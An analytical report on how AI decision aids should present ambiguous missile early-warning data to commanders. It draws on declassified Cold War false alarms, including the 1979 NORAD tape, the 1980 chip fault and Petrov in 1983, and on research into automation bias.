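# How AI Decision Aids Should Present Ambiguous Early-Warning Data to Military Commanders

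## How a missile warning reaches a commander and where AI enters

Early warning means detecting and assessing a possible missile attack before the missiles arrive. The United States built its first warning radars in the 1950s to spot Soviet bombers, and turned to missiles soon after. Early warning now draws on satellites that detect rocket launches, radars that track objects in flight, and intelligence about what the other side has been doing. A watch officer, the person on shift at a warning centre, uses this evidence to first judge whether an alarm is real. Commanders above the watch officer, up to the head of state, act on that assessment.

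A lot of software already sits between the sensors and those people, and militaries want AI to do more of the work of merging data from many sensors, scoring threats, and writing the summary that goes to superiors. Software that does this while a person still decides is called a decision aid. How such an aid should handle doubtful data depends on where it sits in the warning chain, so this section describes the chain first.

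Much of how a missile warning reaches a commander is secret. One of the fuller public official accounts is a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Hayes cautions that newer systems may have replaced some of the procedures but thinks the basic design still holds.

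### From the satellite to the president

The warning process starts when infrared satellites detect heat from a missile's burning motor shortly after launch. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the system of that time compared each heat signature with signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. Under the 2011 instruction, crews at Buckley in Colorado run the satellites, and a control station there merges the satellites' data into event reports for the warning centres.

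Next, ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California, Massachusetts and elsewhere track the missile itself. They should pick up a missile fired from a submarine near the coast within minutes of launch. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes several minutes longer to come into view.

Strategic Command divides the work on this data into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a real event from a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to judge whether it threatens anyone of concern to the United States. Notification means telling the command centres by data link or voice. People work at each stage. In the branch that warns forces overseas, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which helps prevent accidental reports,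 but the site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis.

For an attack on North America the formal assessment belongs to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace. Crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary view on whether an attack is under way, according to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. (Blair co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and wants launch procedures slowed down.)

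The form of that assessment matters to anyone designing an aid, because the aid's confidence scores will appear next to it. The only official value Hayes quotes is YES, in a requirement that crews assess every nuclear detonation afresh, even if they have already "assessed as YES" the events before it. A score of 80 per cent does not obviously correspond to a YES, so a designer would need to get the full set of grades, and the rule for choosing between them, from the command.

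Then the telephones. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference call:

- A missile display conference brings together the duty officers of four command posts, who look at whatever the sensors have found.
- A threat assessment conference adds senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts some precautions to help forces survive.
- A missile attack conference brings in the president.

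Very few warnings reach the higher levels of review. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to look at possible threats to North America. Four events reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third. Watch officers are therefore used to alarms that turn out to be nothing, and an AI aid has to work for people with that experience.

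If an alarm reaches the president, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options. Blair puts the shortest such briefing at thirty seconds, after which the president may face pressure to decide in six minutes or less. The president's advisers should also be on the call, but in exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, many and sometimes all of them failed to join in time.

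### The clock

Blair gives a flight time of 30 minutes for a missile launched from the other side of the planet and 15 minutes for one launched from a submarine closer to its target.

| | ICBM | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | 30 min | 15 min |
| Preliminary assessment, from first sensor reports | 3 min | 3 min |
| Shortest briefing of the president | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Getting US silo missiles away after the order | up to 5 min | up to 5 min |
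| Left for everything else | about 21 min | about 6 min |

"Everything else" includes detecting the launch by satellite, confirming it by radar, finding the president, and making the decision. The right-hand column is close to Blair's six minutes, which suggests that his figure describes something like the submarine case. Andrew Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates 18 to 28 minutes for an ICBM attack, but he subtracts only the time needed to launch, so his figure still includes the time for assessment. Warning times were already short in the 1960s, when early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes against ICBMs and another system gave three to seven against submarine launches, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records.

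Russia has similarly little time to respond, since ICBMs take under half an hour in either direction. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe both the Russian and American systems as sprawling Cold War networks under a single decision-maker. The best-known difference is that Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff carry nuclear briefcases, as well as the president. China's system is simpler and newer, and India and Pakistan put theirs under collective bodies, so a display that suits an American warning centre may not suit another country's.

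### Two ways of being wrong

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm), or it and its users can fail to recognise a real one (a miss). Strategic Command counts a missed missile as a "mission failure". Making the system more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. The 2011 instruction states that operators can adjust this balance but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

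The United States has made opposite policy choices about how to balance speed against false alarms for two kinds of attack. For short-range missiles aimed at troops overseas, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, because a false report only makes some people take shelter for no reason. For an attack on the homeland, Strategic Command wants almost no errors. Both kinds of warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, and Hayes worries that a fault in one could affect the other. The same concern applies to software, because an alert threshold that is sensible for a base in the Gulf would be reckless at NORAD.

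False alarms are so dangerous because of launch on warning, a plan to fire before incoming missiles land, based on sensor data alone. American officials usually say "launch under attack", which *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* defines as firing US ICBMs after the enemy's have launched but before they hit. The plan is attractive because missiles in silos and the headquarters that command them are easy targets. The National Security Archive (2019) records that insiders worried about an accidental launch after a warning failure, and treats such risks as a logical result of war plans that targeted missile bases and command centres for rapid destruction.

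Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, think the chance of a massive launch against a nonexistent threat is extremely low. People have caught every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision, and a president who receives a wrong assessment can still choose to wait. They worry more about confusion during a real war. Blair replies, in effect, that waiting is harder than this suggests, because checklists and expectations push the president towards quick approval. He also reports that presidents have several times been notified of ambiguous threats in progress, which did not happen even in the close calls of the Cold War. These claims are compatible. The record of catching false warnings is reassuring, but it comes from an era when fewer alarms reached the president.

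An aid that simply made everyone more doubtful would not be safe, because leaders can also err by doubting a true warning. Chambers and colleagues warn that a president might lack enough confidence in a true assessment to act on it in time. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes responding to a false attack and failing to respond to a real one as the two unacceptable risks of deciding in a hurry. To address them, it proposes letting the president order a delayed response.

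### Why two sensors

The main technical defence against false alarms is a rule the military calls "dual phenomenology". As Chambers and colleagues describe it, two independent sources using different physical principles must confirm a signal before anyone treats it as a viable threat. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so sunlight on a cloud that fools the satellite should not show up on radar.

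The rule has some gaps, starting with coverage. A sensor system's status counts as green if it covers 75 per cent of the threat area, so a system with green status can still leave a quarter of the area unwatched by that type of sensor. Two satellites viewing the same launch from different angles locate it more accurately, which Strategic Command values, but both still detect heat. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* also pairs infrared sensors with those that detect nuclear explosions. This combination confirms an attack beyond doubt, but only after a weapon has detonated, which is too late for anyone planning to launch on warning.

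Timing is also a problem because the second sensor reports minutes after the first. Blair says that Strategic Command now tries to save time by starting the launch protocol before anyone has confirmed an attack. The two-sensor rule governs the formal assessment, but people can still form a view before the second sensor reports.

Data from independent sensors can also lose that independence on its way to commanders. In 1980, data from the satellites and the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles went directly to all four command posts. NORAD also sent its own analysis of the same data, so duty officers had two separate displays to compare. If all the data had gone only through NORAD's computers, a single fault there could have affected what the Pentagon received from both sensors.

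### Real, a missile, an attack

An ambiguous warning can raise at least three different questions, and the four events that reached the second level of conference in 1979 and 1980 together cover all of them.

One question is whether the signal is real, meaning that something out in the world caused it. In November 1979 someone let simulated attack data into NORAD's live computer system, and in June 1980 a faulty chip in a communications processor put 2s in messages where there should have been zeros. No sensor had detected anything in either case. The remedy for this kind of doubt is to check the source of the signal.

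A signal can be real and still not come from a missile launch. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body in a low, decaying orbit and generated a false launch report. Infrared sensors can also react to jet afterburners. A second type of sensor helps a great deal in such cases.

The last question is whether a real missile is part of an attack. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Launches from there were not unusual, but Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser the next day that one missile's projected track had fanned out over Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the duty staff had established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. Every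 sensor had worked, and more sensors would only have increased confidence that the launches were real. A few more minutes of flight showed that they were not an attack. Knowledge of the other side's habits also helps, and Chambers and colleagues say analysts do weigh the international situation at this point.

A single confidence score of 90 per cent could mean confidence that the satellite is working, that the object is a missile, or that the country is under attack. A tired officer may well mistake confidence in the satellite for confidence that the country is under attack.

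### What AI does in warning now

Rule-based software has done part of this job for years. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe early-warning systems that use fixed rules to identify a launch and work out the missile's path, then pass the result to human operators to validate. The same input always gives the same output, which makes mistakes easier to trace. They also describe Pathfinder, a newer NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, the data was in separate systems and nobody could see all of it together.

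The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) draws on a February 2025 workshop of thirty people from government, universities and think tanks. The participants believed that AI, mostly the older rule-based kind, was already in parts of the nuclear command system, mainly in early warning and signal processing. They thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind that writes text. Because the meeting was unclassified, it is good evidence of what informed people believe but weaker evidence of what is installed. The participants also knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add more AI.

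Participants put early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI and decision support among the riskier ones. This is hard to reconcile with another point made at the same meeting, that the most worrying outputs are those that inform a rapid decision and that no human can check. A warning picture four minutes into a submarine attack fits that description fairly well.

In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, Strategic Command promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" is welcome because it extends the promise to warning data. But a human in the loop can still see only what the software selects. This is a practical worry because of automation bias, the habit of giving machine advice more weight than the evidence warrants.

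The number of missiles that crews must track is one reason to want more automation. A quiet shift at Buckley might see six to twenty missiles, Hayes notes, while recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. Defence companies are turning to AI firms for help. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that Northrop Grumman said in July 2026 it would work with the AI firm Camgian on air and missile defence, and that BAE has a similar arrangement with Scale AI.

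The call for proposals that Peck writes about, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is the clearest public statement of what the Pentagon would like to buy. Proposals are due on 24 September 2026. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, wants software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated view of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and preferably two. The call covers missile and space threats generally and does not mention nuclear warning, but a tool like this will probably enter the nuclear chain eventually, because the two kinds of warning share so much.

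The call encouragingly requires outputs to come with "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance", meaning a record of where each piece of information came from. But it also requires the same confidence-scored alerts to support workflows with an analyst in the loop, workflows that a human only supervises, and fully automated workflows. This is concerning because these workflows need quite different alerts, since an analyst can use a caveat that an automated workflow will probably drop. The call sets exact figures for speed but none for how accurate the confidence scores must be. It lists proof that a vendor can validate its model against realistic test cases only among the "differentiators", the extras that help one bid beat another.

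The emphasis on seconds also looks slightly misplaced. Going from five seconds to two saves three seconds out of a three-minute assessment. People spend most of that assessment working out what the display means and whether to believe it, and a faster feed doesn't help them do either.

AI could save serious time by doing more of the interpretation, but this is also where the trouble starts. A satellite records the brightness, shape and duration of a patch of heat. The control station reduces that data to an event report, and the warning centre reduces the report to an assessment. In the most hurried cases, the assessment travels upward by voice or video call, and the president may get thirty seconds of it. The chain could not work without these reductions, but each one discards details that someone further up might have questioned, such as a second satellite that saw nothing or an attack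 that seemed oddly small. The small size of the apparent attack was part of the reason a Soviet watch officer doubted his satellites in 1983.

Strategic Command repeatedly demands that warning information be "unambiguous". Hayes calls this demand "likely often misleading if not delusational", because real information in a crisis is rarely unambiguous. Software built to meet that demand will give clear answers whether or not the data support them. The designer has to decide which uncertainties each layer of processing must preserve, and how to present them to someone who has a few minutes at most and can still act on them.

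## What people could see when they caught past false alarms

Past false alarms are the best evidence of which details an aid should preserve, because people caught them by noticing details. Four are documented well enough to show what was on the screen, what contradicted it, who noticed, how long that took and how far the response went. Declassified memos describe the two American cases, from 1979 and 1980. The account of the 1983 Soviet case comes largely from one officer's memory, and there is even less public evidence on the Russian alarm of 1995.

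### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a secret memo, which survives in *NORAD False Alarm* with a covering note by Odom (1979), a White House military aide. The data came from a test scenario, so it looked like a real attack. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false, and thought they were right to start alerting people.

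Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, were better placed because they could check NORAD's version against their direct sensor feeds. Within sixty seconds they had noticed things that could not happen in a real mass attack. NORAD's own people began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars that should have been tracking them showed none, and the infrared satellites had detected no matching launches. Brown added that the satellites and radars were working normally. Otherwise, the lack of detections would have meant little. Officers also checked the raw satellite data, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

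Brown says it took under six minutes to reach a firm judgment. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight, perhaps because it counts from a different moment. By then the Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters had also taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

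Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert. Brown had reasons to reassure Carter, but his version is probably right because he was writing in secret to someone who could check it. In a famous story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was one minute from telephoning the president when the all-clear came. Notes that Odom took at the time, released in 2020, cast doubt on this story. Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in his memory.

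Nobody ever fully explained the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the failure, and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both. NORAD still got a separate test site to keep exercise data off the live system. The officers were right to reject the warning even though they didn't know what was wrong with the computer. An aid could similarly help by showing that two feeds disagree, even when the cause is unknown.

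### June 1980: numbers that kept changing

The faulty chip behind the June 1980 false alarms probably first caused trouble on 28 May. For six seconds Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. According to *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), Harold Brown's report to President Carter, nobody raised an alert because the display was so brief, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

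The false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted half an hour. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) from records that sometimes conflict.

| Minutes from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
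| 3 | NORAD reports all clear |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
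| 29 | NORAD issues a formal "NO" |
| 32 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command's alert ends a minute later |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigation that every command post had decided within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were getting significantly different numbers. Harold Brown adds that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers could see the mismatch without asking anyone. At one point the display showed that 220 ICBMs had already landed, which people in the Pentagon had good reason to doubt.

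NORAD never saw the false data because its screens got their information by another route, and it could not see what the other command posts were receiving. When Strategic Air Command telephoned to ask about the missiles on its screens, NORAD's screens showed none. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages. It also changed the test message it sent constantly over the lines, which had used the format of a real attack warning with zeros for the number of missiles.

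Thirty-two minutes is a long time if everyone knew within minutes that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater explain the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew the threat wasn't real. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous because NORAD had assessed the data as false nine minutes before the conference began, and I think the timeline supports him.

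The conference was meant to calm things down, but calling it led another plane, Pacific Command's, to take off.

Podvig blames the procedures. Operators had checklists with no option for distrusting the system, so an operator who believed the display was wrong had no approved way to act on that belief.

The next alarm supports him. On 6 June NORAD was running its computers in the 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault, and it succeeded. A software fix meant to catch the error missed it. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 ICBMs and its crews started their engines again, three days after the same equipment had fooled them. NORAD formally answered "NO" after three and a half minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. (The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), from Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference that day. Harold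 Brown mentions only a missile display conference, the two senators list no threat assessment conference for that date, and Podvig thinks the auditors made a mistake.)

Until then, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the new orders required him to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version first. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, describes the rule as waiting for either direct sensor data or a NORAD confidence grade of at least medium. The change was sensible and easy to make, and it let the officer act on a doubt when the equipment had already given him reason for it.

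### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for validating warnings from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

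American officers had heard something similar during the October 1979 alarm over the old rocket body. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes picking up the telephone at four in the morning to hear NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system", with four or five minutes left. That confidence had some basis, since the radar had tracked a real object, but it did not establish whether the object was a missile. The Pentagon's duty officer considered raising the alert level but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

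Petrov gave several reasons for doubting his own alarm:

- There were only five missiles. He told an interviewer in 2004, in a piece that the Sun Journal carried, that an American first strike would have used hundreds.
- The system was new, and he didn't completely trust it, as WGBH (2017) reports. It had entered service that year, and Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, relay his belief that investigators later blamed human error to avoid admitting that the hardware had been rushed.
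- Nobody else could see the missiles. Physics Today cites the silence of the ground radars, and Petrov told the BBC that a support group of "satellite radar operators" had registered nothing.
- The alert was too clean. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all in those circumstances.

The lack of radar detections is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden and colleagues explain that the radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For the first several minutes, the radars would have detected nothing whether or not missiles were coming. A missing detection counts against an attack only once the sensor should have picked something up, so a display that shows "no radar detection" without indicating when one would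 be due can reassure people too early.

The small number of missiles is a better argument for a false alarm, but it depends on an assumption about how the United States would attack. Petrov had learned in training to expect an all-out attack. American war plans had included limited strikes since the mid-1970s, so a small attack was unlikely but possible.

Forden and colleagues think sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana were aligned at that moment, and high clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. The system reported more launches as different clouds caught the sun. If so, all five reported launches came from the same error, and the screen should not have shown more certainty with each one. The many checks would not have helped much either if they all examined the same misleading light. The next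 year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the missile fields from a different angle.

Petrov was much less sure than his report suggested. He said in 2004 that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" certain, and in 2013 he put the odds at 50-50. But in his first telephone call he told his superiors firmly that it was a false alarm. He was right, though a commander hearing that call had no way to know that he thought he might be wrong. Petrov then had to wait to find out, for 15 minutes by his 2004 account and 23 by his 2013 account.

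### How much depended on Petrov

Petrov is popularly credited with saving the world, and Bruce Blair, the former Global Zero leader, took a similar view. He believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig disagrees. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, which quotes both men, includes his point that there were at least three layers of assessment and decision above Petrov's command centre. Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union planned at the time to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. On this view, a confirmed warning would at worst have led to a preliminary command that readied the forces, with no launch until warheads exploded on Soviet soil.

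Podvig makes the stronger case on whether the Soviet Union would have launched missiles, because he argues from how its system worked. Blair argues from how frightened people behave, which is harder to dismiss than the system's formal structure would suggest. Soviet leaders were certainly frightened. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and by 1983 the Soviet leader, told the agency its main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike. Three weeks before the alarm, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

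The officers above Petrov may also have known about the alarm already. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered people there calling him for information. His judgment would then have been one input among several. It still mattered, because if he had confirmed the attack, everyone above him would have started from that report and had to find reasons to doubt it.

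### January 1995: one rocket off Norway

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar picked up a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights, but it was large, had several stages, and looked to the radar crew rather like an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

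Unlike in the other false alarms, the radar had detected a real rocket, and only its purpose was in doubt. The small size of the apparent attack had reassured Petrov, but it was not reassuring here, because a single warhead exploding at high altitude might blind Russia's radars before a larger strike. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, the Russians could tell it was not a threat because it was heading away from their territory. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

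Russia's satellites could have offered limited help. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig's 2002 survey, concludes that the system could probably detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches. A failure to detect one missile off Norway would therefore have proved little. Detecting no launches from the American missile fields would have been stronger evidence against a large attack, which would probably have included missiles based there.

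The response apparently went further than in any earlier case. The warning activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and he announced the next day that he had used it for the first time. Analysts disagree about how serious this was. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to look in command. But even on the least serious interpretation, an alarm that one letter could have prevented reached the president in a year when relations with the West were fairly good.

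### Doubt can also be wrong

All four warnings were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. These cases therefore can't show that people are good at catching false alarms or that an aid should encourage their scepticism. No country has detected a real large-scale nuclear attack, so nobody knows how often the same kinds of doubt would have led people to dismiss a true warning.

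Luck also helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers, though the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult. The Archive also summarises an argument by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, that officials might have been more nervous if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Petrov thought that his colleagues, all professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have passed the alarm on had they been on duty.

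American officials also worried about dismissing a real attack as a false alarm. After three false alarms in two weeks, Harold Brown promised Carter that the experience would not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. An enemy could in principle send such data deliberately. Podvig notes that training people to expect this trick makes them reluctant to dismiss any warning, including one caused by a faulty chip.

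Israel's experience in October 1973 is the standard example of fatal doubt about a real warning. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. When both armies massed near the front lines, Egypt was holding an exercise, which gave an innocent explanation for its part of the buildup. A similar scare that spring had led to an expensive partial mobilisation and no war. King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister in late September, and Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria in the last days before the war. The analysts saw much of this but still rated war unlikely until shortly before the attack. Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October, before Israel had mobilised most of its reserves.

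The 1973 analysts reasoned much as Petrov did in 1983. They doubted the warning because it didn't fit their theory of how the enemy would have to fight, and because there had been recent false alarms. Petrov turned out to be right and the analysts wrong, but neither could have been certain beforehand. The doubts in November 1979 and June 1980 had a firmer basis, because working sensors that should have detected an attack detected nothing. An aid should distinguish doubt based on a theory of the enemy from doubt based on sensor readings, because a commander has much better grounds for trusting the second.

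### What a display must not hide

Podvig asks readers to imagine June 1980 with an AI-generated assessment in place of the flickering numbers. Strategic Air Command could still have telephoned NORAD, but the call might not have settled anything if NORAD didn't know how the software had produced the screen. The facts that helped people doubt correctly are mostly ones that such software could easily remove:

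- Raw data, including its inconsistencies. The missile counts in June 1980 jumped about and differed between command posts. A program that merged them into one steady estimate would have produced a more convincing false alarm.
- The sensor's record. This means how long it has been in service, what has fooled it before, and whether those conditions are present now. Petrov was an engineer who had worked on the satellite system and knew some of this himself. An officer who has just transferred in will not.
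- A second sensor's silence, with a note of whether that sensor is working and whether it should have seen anything yet. A blank space on a screen can mean "nothing there", "too early" or "out of order".
- The size and pattern of the apparent attack. A label such as "missile strike" conceals the difference between five missiles and five hundred. The number deserves a prominent place, but the 1995 alarm is a reason not to let software treat a small attack as a false one.
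- Political context. It helped people doubt in 1979, pushed the other way in 1983, and misled the Israelis in 1973, so it belongs beside the sensor evidence where a commander can weigh it separately. It should include notices of planned launches and exercises, which are of no use in a foreign ministry's files.

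## When people trust a machine's advice too much or too little

The officers who caught the Cold War false alarms had to decide how much to trust their equipment. An AI aid would give their successors more advice to evaluate, and people sometimes trust a machine's advice too much and sometimes too little.

Automation bias, or giving machine advice too much weight, leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows advice that is wrong, as when a watch officer confirms an attack because the aid scores it at 90 per cent, even though working radars that should detect the missiles show nothing. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine did not flag, as when an officer overlooks a real launch because the aid raised no alert.

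Omission errors are harder to catch because nothing prompts anyone to look. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how people who review safety cases treat a system's failure to report a problem as evidence that there is none, even when the system could not have detected one. A watch officer who was reassured too early by a blank radar display would make the same mistake.

Algorithm aversion is the habit of rejecting good machine advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment* that someone without automation bias may still have plenty of algorithm aversion. A crew can get better at rejecting bad advice without getting better at accepting good advice, so a designer has to check for both.

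### Why people defer to machines

The simplest explanation is that accepting a ready-made answer takes less effort than thinking. In CTC Sentinel (2025), Nicholas Clark, a former special operations intelligence officer, describes an experiment in which people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT users put in less effort with each essay and often ended up copying and pasting. The habit formed quickly, though writing essays is very different from assessing missile warnings.

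Divided attention is another cause. A person with several jobs to do will give the least attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. This matters in a warning centre because an alarm creates more jobs, such as making telephone calls, working through checklists and answering superiors' questions.

People also learn to be careless when they use reliable machines. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an aid gives ten alerts a shift and gets one in a thousand wrong. Its user will work a hundred shifts, on average, between errors, and each shift without one will make checking seem more like a waste of time. Stein reports the same pattern among experts in aviation, medicine and nuclear work, who check less and consider fewer explanations when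 they use an accurate system.

Finally, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering", in which people rely on a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt if things go wrong. An officer who follows the aid into a mistake can blame the aid and whoever bought it, but one who overrides it and is wrong bears the blame alone.

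Crews with no psychological bias towards trusting a machine may still act on its output because their orders require it. Strategic Air Command's duty officer was in roughly this position until his orders changed after the June 1980 alarms.

### The early experiments

Much of the early research was about cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

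When the aid did not flag a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59 per cent of the time. Students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

These figures cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so we can't tell from them whether participants would have done better overall without it. The participants were also students, and no lives were at stake. Still, the result suggests that leaving the raw data on the screen may not be enough, because the correct answer was visible throughout and many students either didn't look at it or didn't act on it.

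In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Instructions and ordinary practice did not get rid of it. They attributed the problem mainly to attention, since people monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their time. The findings on teams and instructions count against relying on a second officer, or on a reminder in the manual to stay alert, to prevent the bias.

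### The Patriot shootdowns

The standard military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March, a battery's equipment classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) concluded in its accident summary that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Had they waited to fire, the equipment would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet after the equipment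 mistook it for a ballistic missile.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, which seems fair. An automated aid made the original error, and the error went uncorrected because defaulting to the automatic settings was established practice. Calling this automation bias is reasonable if the term isn't taken to mean that a few operators were gullible, since they did what the army had trained them to do.

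The training also made some sense, because a crew under ballistic missile attack has very little time and trusting the equipment may keep it alive. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted in *Patriot System Performance* that the batteries had up to 4,000 chances to observe a friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The army had designed its procedures for heavy missile attacks but used them where friendly aircraft were far more common than missiles. Missile warning has a more extreme version of this problem, because nearly everything the sensors detect is harmless.

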